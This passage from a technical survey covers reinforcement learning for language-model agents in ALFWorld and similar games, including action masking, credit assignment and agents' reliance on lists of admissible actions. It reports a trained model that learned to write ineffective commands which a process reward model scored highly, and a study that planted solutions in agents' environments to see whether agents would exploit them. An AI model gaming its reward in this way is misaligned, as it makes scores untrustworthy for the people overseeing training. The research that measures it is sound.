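This *length bias* is a particular problem in reinforcement learning because the agent learns only about commands it tries. If the best command is long, the agent may rarely try it.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, proposed two corrections as part of a system called TWOSOME. Both divide the logarithm of the score by the length of the command:

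- token normalisation: log P(a | x) / N, where N is the number of tokens
- word normalisation: log P(a | x) / W, where W is the number of words

The last two columns of the table use word normalisation. Token normalisation overcorrects, because the later tokens of a word are often easy to predict. Tan and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, which splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The model typically gave "ch" a probability of at most 0.2, but gave "op" a probability of 0.9 to 0.99 after "ch". With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, the whole word has a probability of 0.095. Token normalisation raises this to √0.095, or about 0.31, so the command scores about three times as high only because the model splits the word.

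The tests covered two tasks in Overcooked, a cooking game, and two in VirtualHome. With word normalisation, the agent learned the best policy in all four. Without normalisation, it learned quickly in three but then suddenly got much worse. Token normalisation was more stable but slow in Overcooked.

TWOSOME's agents learned rules that common sense doesn't supply. In Overcooked, a cutting board holds only one item, but an untrained model may keep trying to add lettuce to a board that already has a tomato on it. In one VirtualHome task, the agent has to bring milk and chips to the living room and turn on the television, but it can't press the switch with both hands full. It had to learn to put something down first, and its only reward came at the end of the task.

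An agent trained to heat a pancake also completed the television task 97% of the time, without any training on that task. Scores on general language tests hardly changed. The largest drop was from 33% to 30%, on a test called MMLU.

Some of the method's success comes from its prompts. Tan and colleagues found that LLaMA gives higher probability to words that have just appeared in its input, so they made sure the prompt named the objects the task needed. They also reworded some commands to suit the situation. They acknowledge that their method takes far more time and computation than training a small network from scratch with PPO, although the small network needs more experience. Their small PPO network learned nothing in VirtualHome until they masked the actions that were unrelated to the task.

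### Masking and penalties

A designer can keep an agent away from inadmissible actions by masking them or by penalising the agent for trying them, but the two methods teach it different things. Suppose a policy has three actions with *logits* (scores before conversion to probabilities) of 2, 1 and 0, and the first action is inadmissible. An action i with logit l_i has probability π_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j). If the agent takes action a, the gradient of log π_a is 1 − π_a for that action's logit and −π_i for every other logit l_i.

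| | Action 1 (inadmissible) | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability without a mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability with a mask | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Gradient after action 2, no mask | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Gradient after action 2, mask | 0 | +0.27 | −0.27 |

Learning multiplies the gradient by the advantage. With the mask, the logit of the inadmissible action gets no gradient, so the agent learns nothing about that action in this state. With a penalty, the agent must try the inadmissible action, action 1, to learn to avoid it. If it then receives an advantage of, say, −1, it changes the three logits in proportion to −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09.

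The difference matters if someone later removes the mask. Suppose training has raised the logit of action 2 to 3 and lowered that of action 3 to −2. With the mask, the agent picks action 2 more than 99% of the time. Without it, the agent picks the inadmissible action 27% of the time, because its logit is still 2. In a real network the logits share weights, so the masked logit may drift, but training does not specifically push it down.

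Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that learning with a mask is still a correct policy-gradient method for the masked policy. They then compared masks and penalties in μRTS, a simple strategy game in which a worker harvests resources. To issue a command, the agent must first choose the location of one of its units. On the smallest map, a random choice is right 12.5% of the time, and on the largest only 0.35%. The table shows the average points per game, with the best of four penalty sizes for each map:

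| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalizing invalid actions failed on all but the smallest map because the agent almost never found a valid action that earned a reward. With the largest penalty on the 10 × 10 map, the agent learned to avoid invalid locations altogether but scored nothing.

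Agents trained with a mask did much worse when it was removed. On the largest map, they chose an invalid location about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still scored far higher than agents trained with penalties, because they had learned what to do with a valid unit.

The software also has to compute the gradient from the masked probabilities. When Huang and Ontañón used the mask only to choose actions, the agent needed 49% of the training time to solve the largest map, compared with 18% when they also used the mask in the gradient.

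### How agents train on ALFWorld now

Even before reinforcement learning, a language model is much more likely to choose sensible commands than the networks in μRTS were, so penalties have a better chance of working. Most recent experiments on ALFWorld rely on penalties or wasted turns rather than a mask. Many use the set-up that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) described in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* and released as software called verl-agent.

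At each turn, the prompt contains the same kinds of input that Chen and Chen's agents received in the first section, including the list of admissible actions. It instructs the model to reason step by step and then write one admissible action between tags. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) still uses this format, with the last two steps as history, up to 512 tokens per response and up to 50 turns per task. Each update uses eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

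In this software, the model writes its reasoning and its action as free text, whereas GLAM and TWOSOME score the commands on the list. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens. The model can therefore reason before it acts, and the software doesn't need to run it once per command. But the software only shows the model the list and doesn't restrict it to those commands, so the model can still waste a turn on a command that isn't listed.

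Some projects also subtract a penalty for each invalid action, which is 0.1 in *RewardFlow*. It is unclear which errors count as invalid. According to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, the format check in verl-agent only looks for missing tags and Chinese characters. If the penalty depends on the same check, a well-formed command that is not on the list uses up a turn but incurs no penalty.

*RewardFlow* measured how these errors changed as Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on ALFWorld:

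| Updates | Invalid actions | Invalid states ("Nothing happens") | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 33.1% | 4.1% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.3% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.1% | 62.8% |

The model learned to follow the list within the first 50 updates. Success then rose by another 18 points. Almost no invalid actions were left by then, so the model must have been learning to choose better among the admissible ones.

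Models that learn by imitation may keep more of these errors. The agents from *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, described in the first section, learned from a stronger model's actions and had no reinforcement learning of their own. They wrote well-formed but inadmissible commands in 11.8% of turns. They were also a third of the size of the model in the table and sampled their words more randomly, so the training method is probably not the only reason for the difference.

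### Which action deserves the credit?

An agent that chooses only admissible actions still has to learn which of them helped. If it completes the apple task in 20 steps and receives a single reward at the end, the reward doesn't show that heating the apple was essential or that visiting cabinet 3 was unnecessary.

The usual starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not need a separate network to estimate expected rewards. The agent attempts the same task several times from the same starting state. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every action in it, so the visit to cabinet 3 gets as much credit as heating the apple.

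The method of Feng and colleagues, GiGPO, adds a second comparison between single actions. Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, partly because agents go in circles. The software finds these repeated states, called *anchor states*, and compares the actions that the agent took there. It scores each action by the discounted reward that followed:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

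Suppose that in three attempts the agent has just picked up the apple, and γ is 0.95.

| Next action | What followed | R_t | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the microwave | success on the fourth action | 0.95³ = 0.86 | +0.30 |
| go to cabinet 3 | success on the fifth action | 0.95⁴ = 0.81 | +0.26 |
| go to the garbage can | threw the apple away cold and failed | 0 | −0.56 |

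GiGPO can also divide this second advantage by the standard deviation before adding it to the advantage from GRPO. The comparison needs no extra attempts and takes almost no extra time.

On ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues report that GiGPO reaches success rates of 86.7% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 90.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, more than 12 points above GRPO. Other papers report varying results with the smaller model. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 85.5% for GiGPO and 75.8% for GRPO. *RewardFlow* reports only 74.2% for GiGPO with the original training settings. With 100 updates instead of 150 and 25 turns per task instead of 50, it reports 50.8%, hardly better than GRPO's 49.5%. A success rate for GiGPO is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings, and GiGPO's lead over GRPO may also depend on them.

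### Learning from other attempts

GiGPO scores an action only by what happens later in the same attempt, so a later mistake can make a good action look bad. For example, an agent might go straight from the countertop to the microwave in one attempt, but forget to heat the apple and fail. In another, it might waste a step by going from the countertop to cabinet 3, and then succeed. GiGPO would give going to the microwave a score of 0 and going to the cabinet 0.81. With eight attempts, such misleading scores partly average out.

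*RewardFlow* instead merges the attempts into one graph, joined at the states they share, and counts the steps d from each state to the nearest observed success. A state's value is γ^d, or 0 if no path from it leads to success, and an action's reward is the resulting change in value. In the example, with γ = 0.9, the agent at the countertop is four steps from success, so that state's value is 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Going to the microwave leaves three steps, so the reward is 0.729 − 0.656 = 0.073. Going to the cabinet still leaves four, so the reward is 0. The first attempt gets credit for going to the microwave because the second attempt succeeded from there.

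These rewards only supplement the result of the whole attempt. With Qwen2.5-3B, *RewardFlow* completed 75.5% of ALFWorld tasks using both signals, 59.4% using only the results of whole attempts, and 7.0% using only the rewards for single actions.

The graph also depends on recognising when two states are the same. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats two ALFWorld states as the same if their observations match exactly. But the observation at the garbage can may be identical whether the apple is hot or cold, even though putting it in is right in only one case. *RewardFlow* therefore adds what the agent is carrying and whether it has heated, cooled or cleaned it. Without these details, its success rate fell from 75.5% to 53.9%.

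### Filtering out steps that did nothing

Inadmissible actions cause a similar problem because the game always replies "Nothing happens". If the software treated this reply as a state, an agent whose command failed at an empty cabinet would be in the same state as one whose command failed while it held a hot apple next to the garbage can. The graph would then contain a shortcut from the cabinet to success that doesn't exist in the game.

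*RewardFlow* removes such steps before it builds the graph. Without the filter, success fell from 75.5% to 60.2%. GiGPO, which builds no graph, gained less. In a separate test with longer training, adding both the filter and the more detailed states raised its success rate from 75.2% to 78.6%, compared with 82.8% for the full *RewardFlow* method.

The filter leaves inadmissible responses in the data that updates the policy. They keep any reward or penalty from the environment, and the result of the whole attempt also counts toward their score. If the software deleted these responses, the model would lose the signal that teaches it to choose from the list.

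An agent can learn to write actions that aren't on the list if its reward doesn't depend on the list. In a second test, *RewardFlow* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld with scores from AgentPRM, a process reward model, which is a separate model that scores each action. Training stopped after about 57 updates. In four sample attempts with 100 turns in total, every action was inadmissible, often because the model had combined several commands into one, and all four attempts failed. AgentPRM still gave these actions an average score of 97.8. In the same 100 situations, AgentPRM's own agent chose only admissible actions, and their average score was 0.19. The trained model had learned to write commands that scored well but had no effect, because the software checked the format of each response but not whether the action was on the list.

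## How many errors does a list prevent, and do agents come to depend on it?

Most agents that train on ALFWorld are given a list of admissible actions in their prompt at every turn, so their scores don't show how they would do without it. In September 2026, Che and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with and without the list, giving it 64 attempts at each task and at most 30 turns per attempt. The prompt without the list still showed eleven action templates, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", so the test compares having the list with having only templates.

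| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | With list | Without list |
|---|---|---|
| Action failure rate | 63.3% | 98.4% |
| Turns per attempt | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| Actions carried out per attempt | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Successful attempts | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | 56.2% | 1.1% |

The third row is the number of turns multiplied by the share of turns that didn't fail. The apple task needs at least six actions, so an agent that carries out one action in every two attempts can't finish it. An agent that carries out ten or eleven actions can finish, but only if it finds the apple quickly.

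Even with the list in the prompt, nearly two-thirds of the model's turns achieved nothing. Enforcing the list in software, for example with a mask or by making the model try again as AutoHarness does, would have stopped most of these commands before they reached the game.

The failure rate also counts a repeated mistake each time it occurs, so a model that keeps sending the same bad command can fail on nearly every turn. Without the list, the model spent 66% of its turns repeating a cycle of observations and actions, compared with 25% with the list.

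Some of these errors are probably just wrong names. When Chen and Chen removed the list from the prompts of six models, none of them solved any games. One well-trained agent wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the object's name was "coffeetable 1". The prompt kept only the last two steps, so the opening description of the room, which names the furniture, would soon have dropped out. After that, the list was the agent's main source of names. Keeping the names in the prompt could fix this part of the problem.

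### Training on predictions

Che and colleagues removed the list as part of an audit of *next-observation training*. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) introduced this method, in which the model receives a history, an observation and an action, and predicts the next observation. The reward depends on the prediction, not on whether the agent completes a task. The training is meant to help agents choose better actions by teaching them to foresee the effects.

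For the audit, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played ALFWorld's training games, and Che and colleagues sampled 20,000 steps from the records. Qwen2.5-7B received a reward of 1 if the embeddings of its predicted observation and the true observation had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. Che and colleagues then used these rewards to update Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

Two other versions served as controls. One compared each prediction with an observation from an unrelated step, and the other decided the reward by coin flip.

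| Training | Correct predictions | Failure rate with list | Success with list | Failure rate without list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 63.3% | 11.5% | 98.4% | 0.02% |
| Correct targets | 57.0% | 19.4% | 37.3% | 65.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 14.3% | 34.6% | 49.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 19.5% | 30.4% | 55.7% | 14.3% |

All three kinds of training greatly reduced failures, but correct targets gave no advantage, and without the list they led to the most failures. They also led to the most failures in ScienceWorld, which Che and colleagues tested only without a list. The failure rate there fell from 85.6% to 75.9% with correct targets, 71.2% with mismatched ones and 69.1% with coin flips. In ALFWorld, they also tried a different training method, in which a student model imitates the predictions of a teacher model that sees the next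 observation. Without the list, correct targets again led to more failures than mismatched ones, 71.5% against 63.5%.

When the model had the list, correct targets did help a little, with success in 37.3% of attempts compared with 34.6% for mismatched targets. Knowing what an action will do may help an agent choose among commands that work without helping it write one.

Random rewards surprisingly help, and the audit doesn't fully explain why. The trained models got stuck less often. After coin-flip training, the share of turns spent in loops without the list fell from 66% to 5%. The models' reasoning also mentioned objects they had seen in 28% to 43% of steps, up from 7.5% before training. An agent that drops a failed command and tries another will fail less often, regardless of what it has learned about kitchens.

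The rewards still mattered. When Che and colleagues shuffled them, so that one prediction received another's score, success with the list fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for correct targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched ones. In the mismatched version, shuffling made the predictions much more accurate, yet the agent did worse. The audit apparently covers only one training run per version, so the ranking of the trained models is less certain than the gap between them and the untrained model.

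Training partly made up for the missing list. After training on correct targets, the model carried out about ten actions per attempt without the list. This was roughly as many as the untrained model carried out with the list, and the trained model succeeded almost as often. But every trained version still did at least twice as well with the list.

### Stronger models make fewer illegal moves

Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and it is bad at following rules in other settings too. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), where models read the rules of the board game Ludo and choose a move, Qwen2.5-7B chose illegal moves about 40% of the time, compared with less than 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

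Chess allows a more direct comparison. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) asked models for a move in 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves. They also checked how often the move was among the three best according to Stockfish, a strong chess program.

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, without | Top three, with list | Top three, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |
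| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Random choice from the list | 100% | – | 14.8% | – |

The list almost eliminated Qwen3-8B's illegal moves, but the legal moves the model then chose were no better than random ones. By contrast, o3 hardly needed the list. Without it, o3 and two other models found strong moves slightly more often, though that may be chance. Several others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, found them less often without the list.

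Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on chess, partly by reinforcement learning with rewards based on Stockfish's evaluations. Training raised its share of legal moves without the list from 9.8% to 87.6%. But the trained model found a top-three move only 20.2% of the time without the list, compared with 40.2% with it. An agent can therefore still depend on a list to choose well after it has mostly stopped making illegal choices.

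How an agent gets the list also matters. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models could request the legal moves by calling a tool. A score of 50 meant as many wins as losses against an opponent who moved at random. Without the tool, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7 to 36.7, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3 to 86.7. The extra tool call is a more likely cause of o4-mini's lower score with the tool than the list itself, because the model scored 93.3 when the prompt always contained the legal moves. With only 30 games per setting, chance may also have played a part.

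Larger models have had trouble with action formats too. According to *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 wrote commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise and got stuck repeating them when prompted with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), models made illegal moves even when given the complete list of legal ones, and did so more often in chess than in simpler games.

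A list can also matter during training. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play tic-tac-toe. The model's average reward was 0.75 with the legal moves in the prompt and 0.45 without them.

### What an agent can learn from the list

A command on the list such as "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" reveals where the bowl is. *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) describes the same problem in text adventures, where "unlock box" can appear only if there is a locked box.

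They tested how much DRRN, the agent that chooses from Jericho's list, relies on the meaning of the text by training several versions of it on 12 games. One version received only the name of the current location instead of each observation. Another received a hash of every observation and command, so "move rug" became something like "0x3a04", and two texts that differed by a single word looked unrelated.

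| What the agent received | Average final score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Full text | 21% |
| Location name and readable commands | 12% |
| Hashes only | 25% |

DRRN did at least as well with hashes as with text, although a person couldn't play a game made of hashes. In one game, *Pentari*, its score almost doubled. The agent had played the same game repeatedly, so it could remember which hash had led to points after which other hash. Jericho's list made this possible by keeping the number of commands small enough to memorise.

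The hashes also hid the meaning of the commands, so this result doesn't show that DRRN used clues like "unlock box". The version with location names is better evidence for that. Its highest scores nearly matched the full version's in most games, but it couldn't reach them reliably.

Codes memorised in one game don't help in another. Yao and colleagues also trained a version that had to work out which command came between two successive observations. When they transferred what this version had learned about language in *Zork I* to the similar game *Zork III*, it scored about 1 point out of 7. The hashed version scored about 0.3, no better than an agent that started from scratch. They therefore recommended testing agents on games the agents hadn't trained on, or without the list.

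### A script that solves ALFWorld

ALFWorld tests agents in new games, but Chen and Chen showed in November 2026 that an agent can succeed there while attending to very little. Their set of tests, LOOKOUT, starts with Patrol, a simple script with no language model.

To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol goes through these steps:

1. It ranks the kinds of furniture by how often they held bowls in the training games.
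2. It visits them in that order and opens any that are closed.
3. At each stop, it checks a single fact, whether a bowl is there.
4. Once it finds a bowl, it takes it, cleans it and puts it away, following a fixed routine for this kind of task.

Patrol solved all 134 games set in unfamiliar rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3%, although it has access to the game's hidden state. In familiar rooms, Patrol solved 138 of 140 games.

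A second version of Patrol never reads the observation and looks for the bowl only in the list of admissible actions. It also solved every game in unfamiliar rooms. Chen and Chen then added false entries to the list, so that at every stop the list included an action for taking each bowl in the game. This version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads observations still solved every game.

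A high score in ALFWorld therefore doesn't prove that an agent follows what is happening around it, because it could instead have learned a good search order and a way to spot the target. Chen and Chen had to change the observation and the list separately to find out what trained agents use.

### Changing one input at a time

Chen and Chen first tested single decisions. They took 1,376 situations from games that the expert program had solved and edited them so that the right next action changed. For example, they added a bowl to an empty cabinet, removed a bowl, or made a closed cabinet appear open and empty. They made each edit in the observation, in the list, or in both.

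If A is the action affected by the edit, x the original prompt and x′ the edited one, then the agent's *responsiveness* is

R = σ · [π(A | x′) − π(A | x)],

where σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. An agent that ignores the edit has a responsiveness of 0, and one that follows it perfectly has a responsiveness of 1. Suppose an agent never tries to take a bowl from an empty cabinet, but does so half the time once the observation mentions one. Its responsiveness to that edit is 0.5.

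The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, including versions trained with GiGPO, which compares the actions an agent took from the same state.

| Agent | Edit to observation | Edit to list | Edit to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The larger agent responded more to the observation, and the smaller one more to the list. These figures probably understate how much the agents read the observation, because the prompt tells them to choose an admissible action. If a bowl appears in the observation but "take bowl 1" isn't on the list, an agent that leaves the bowl alone may be following instructions.

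Tests over whole games avoid some of this difficulty. Chen and Chen tested three conditions. In the first, they blanked every observation in the prompt but kept the true list. In the second, they kept the observations but added the false "take" commands. In the third, they blanked the observations and added the false commands. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar rooms.

| Agent | Normal | Observations blanked | False commands in list | Both |
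|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 7 billion | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% |

The larger GiGPO agent completed three-quarters of the games without any observations, using only the task, its own past actions and the list. Blanking the observations lowered its success rate by 17 points, and the false commands lowered it by 8. If these losses had added up, the agent would have solved about 66% of the games with both changes, but it solved only 24%. It could largely make up for losing either the observations or a reliable list, but not for losing both.

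Agents with similar normal scores can rely on very different information. Without observations, the smaller agent trained with GRPO kept less than a third of its success, so it depended on them far more than the GiGPO agents did.

### Failed actions and false hints

In another test, each command to handle an object, such as "take" or "heat", had a 30% chance of leaving the game unchanged and returning "Nothing happens", even though it was admissible. Patrol doesn't check whether its commands work, and its success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%. When Chen and Chen added one rule, to repeat any command that returned "Nothing happens", Patrol solved every game again and needed fewer than two extra steps on average.

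The larger GiGPO agent repeated a failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. But its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, because the list usually helped it notice later a failure that it had ignored in the observation. For example, if it had failed to pick up the apple, the list at the microwave didn't include heating it, and the agent could go back. This took 7.4 extra steps per game.

Chen and Chen got a similar result when they edited single decisions. They replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens" and changed the list to match. The larger GiGPO agent had a responsiveness of 0.03, and only the agent trained with GRPO reacted noticeably, with a responsiveness of 0.30.

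The last test added a hint about where to find the object. With a true hint, the larger GiGPO agent solved 99.3% of the games. With a false one, it went to the wrong place first in every game and solved only 64.9%, 26.9 points below its normal score. It makes sense to check a place that the user has named, but the agent often failed to recover after finding nothing there.

### What the agents never saw in training

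The main limitation of LOOKOUT, which Chen and Chen acknowledge, is that agents may fail its tests simply because nothing similar happened in training. In ordinary ALFWorld, every "take" command on the list works, so an agent has good reason to trust the list. A command that has just failed there will fail again if nothing else changes, so an agent is right to learn not to waste a turn repeating it.

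The results are therefore good evidence that these agents would be fragile if the list were wrong or actions sometimes failed, as a robot's do, but weaker evidence that such agents can't learn to pay attention. Chen and Chen propose to check whether they can learn this by training an agent on disturbed games and testing it again.

They also tested only six models of two sizes, all with the list in their prompts, and played each game once. Agents trained without a list or by imitation might behave differently. Patrol's search order works partly because ALFWorld puts objects in similar places across homes, so such a simple script would do worse in a less regular environment.

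### When an enforced list disappears

Agents can depend even more heavily on a list that software enforces, known as a mask. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained conventional agents, without language models, in the dungeon game Craftax. The best agent trained with a mask alone earned an average reward of 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. An agent of the same design trained without a mask earned 43.9.

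The agents from the previous section that Huang and Ontañón tested in 2020 lost much less performance than the Craftax agents when their mask was removed. The Craftax agents had learned almost nothing about which actions were possible. Their networks represented states where an action was possible and states where it wasn't in nearly the same way, with a correlation of about 0.8, because the mask had always made that distinction for them.

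Training without a mask has a different cost. In Craftax, "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent that hasn't found one yet tries the command elsewhere, and each failure makes it less likely. Since the network shares its weights across all states, the command also becomes less likely on staircases. Under certain assumptions, if the agent has n actions and reaches its first staircase after T updates, the probability of "descend" there is at most

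e^(−K_T) / n,

where K_T is the total downward push from earlier failures. In the experiment, this probability started at 1/43, or 2.3%, and fell below 0.01%. It took the agent more than 100 million frames to recover.

Zabounidis and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained an agent with a mask and also had its network predict which actions were possible. When they removed the true mask, the agent used these predictions as a mask instead. It scored 43.2, about the same as the agent trained without a mask.

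In the audit by Che and colleagues, by contrast, learning to predict correctly didn't reduce failures. The difference may be that software in Craftax used the predictions to block actions. In the audit, nothing connected the model's prediction to its choice of command, and the agent in the apple example took an action it had just predicted would fail.

### Tests on larger models

No published study appears to have changed the list of admissible actions and the observation separately for the frontier models of late 2026. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and other models in a grid world with unreliable sensors and changing conditions. All the frontier models did worse as the grid grew, but the test didn't measure where they got their information.

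In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the environments of agents built on large models, including gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7, to see whether the agents would use them. In a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5% of attempts that a certain command would return the full solution, but used that command in only 0.5% of attempts.

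On software problems, a tool for editing files raised the agents' success but made them less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing straight away instead of looking around. More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solutions they found. In the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of them with the lowest reasoning setting and 46% with the highest.

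The agents may notice more than these results suggest. A model might notice a file called "solution" but leave it alone because using it looks like cheating. LOOKOUT's edits avoid this problem because a bowl in a cabinet isn't suspicious. They also need only prompts and sampled answers, so researchers could try them on a commercial model without access to its weights.

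## How much do observations reduce errors?

Observations, like restrictions on actions, can help an agent avoid errors. They can show which objects exist before the agent plans, whether an action still suits the situation just before the agent takes it, and whether the action worked afterward. Researchers have tested all three uses, but few of the tests change only what the agent observes.

### Which objects exist

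The planner that Huang and colleagues built for VirtualHome received no observations, so it could plan to use a mop in a home that had only a rag. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, gave a similar planner the names and locations of the objects in each home. Their system adds three steps to the original method:

1. It matches each object name in a command to the most similar name in the home.
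2. If several objects share that name, it prefers the one nearest to the objects the agent has just used. It also subtracts points for repeating an action on the same object, so an agent that is opening curtains moves on to the next one.
3. It takes its example plan from a home with similar contents, as well as from a similar task.

The test used GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, on 100 tasks. Executability here is the share of a plan's steps that ran before the first failure, rather than the share of plans that finished without a failure.

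| System | Executability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Huang and colleagues | 16.4% | 33.3% |
| With matching to objects in the home | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| With a choice between objects of the same name | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| With an example from a similar home | 49.8% | 48.7% |

Most of the gain came from matching names to objects that were present. In the main comparison, the full system reached 50.8%, or 3.1 times the original figure. This is an increase of 210%, not the "310% improvement" reported in the abstract.

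The correctness column compares the final state of the home with the result of a plan written by a person. The smallest version of GPT-2 scored 33.4% with plans that averaged one step, so the original method's 33.3% seems to be about what a plan scores for doing almost nothing.

About half of the steps still didn't run. The system had information that a home contained a fridge, but it used the fridge's state, such as whether it was closed, only to choose the example plan.

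A robot has to build its list of objects from camera images. In *Plancraft*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024) measured how small errors in such a list affect a model's success at crafting Minecraft items by moving ingredients between slots. Llama 3.3 70B completed 18% of the tasks when given an exact description of the slots, and 13% when the description came from an image detector that got 86% of the items and quantities right.

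### Facts that the instruction leaves out

An agent may know that an object exists without knowing whether it can move the object. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 16,592 text-based tasks, many of which depend on something the instruction doesn't mention. For example, an agent that has to clear a workbench may find a mug it can lift, a 50 kg cable spool it can't, and a coffee stain it can remove only with a cloth.

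Objects have properties such as weight, and each agent has a weight limit. The agent has to explore to find out where things are. In tasks for two agents, one model controls both. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, from Qwen2.5-3B to Claude Opus 4.6, on seven kinds of task. The table gives success rates for four of them.

| Task | Example | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
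|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | put a cup on a table | 95.9% | 96.6% | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| Explicit collaboration | open a heavy cabinet, with an instruction to cooperate | 92.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 56.0% |
| Tool use | clean a table, after finding a cloth | 84.6% | 80.0% | 85.8% | 56.4% |
| Attribute reasoning | move the heaviest box | 70.1% | 77.8% | 41.9% | 57.4% |
| Implicit collaboration | move a table that is too heavy for one agent | 91.5% | 77.5% | 84.5% | 65.4% |
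| Compound reasoning | clean the heaviest table | 74.1% | 69.2% | 70.6% | 66.7% |
| Compound collaboration | repair a television together, with a tool | 52.5% | 32.0% | 48.5% | 28.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that task completion drops from 85–96% when the instruction fully specifies the action to 29–53% when feasibility depends on unstated facts. But the lower range matches only the results for compound collaboration tasks, which combine several difficulties. Strong models did much better on tasks with one unstated requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.9% of the tool-use tasks and 91.0% of the implicit collaboration tasks.

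Comparing attributes seems to be a separate skill from tool use and implicit collaboration. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.7% of the attribute tasks, far fewer than the older GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which has extra training in reasoning, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at implicit collaboration (84.5% against 63.0%) but worse at comparing attributes (41.9% against 56.3%). Across 12 of the models, scores on attribute tasks had almost no correlation with scores on either of the other two skills.

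Imitation also helped on some tasks much more than others. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,942 successful runs by Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller model's success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on direct commands and from 1.8% to 45.0% on tool use, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on implicit collaboration. It apparently learned to carry out common action sequences but not to identify when a task required a partner.

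The tool tasks also show a limit of action lists. The prompt in *GroundAct* lists the available commands, and the list grows when the agent picks up a tool. An agent without a cloth has no "clean" command. The list is correct, but it doesn't show that picking up the cloth would add one.

### Why seeing everything can hurt

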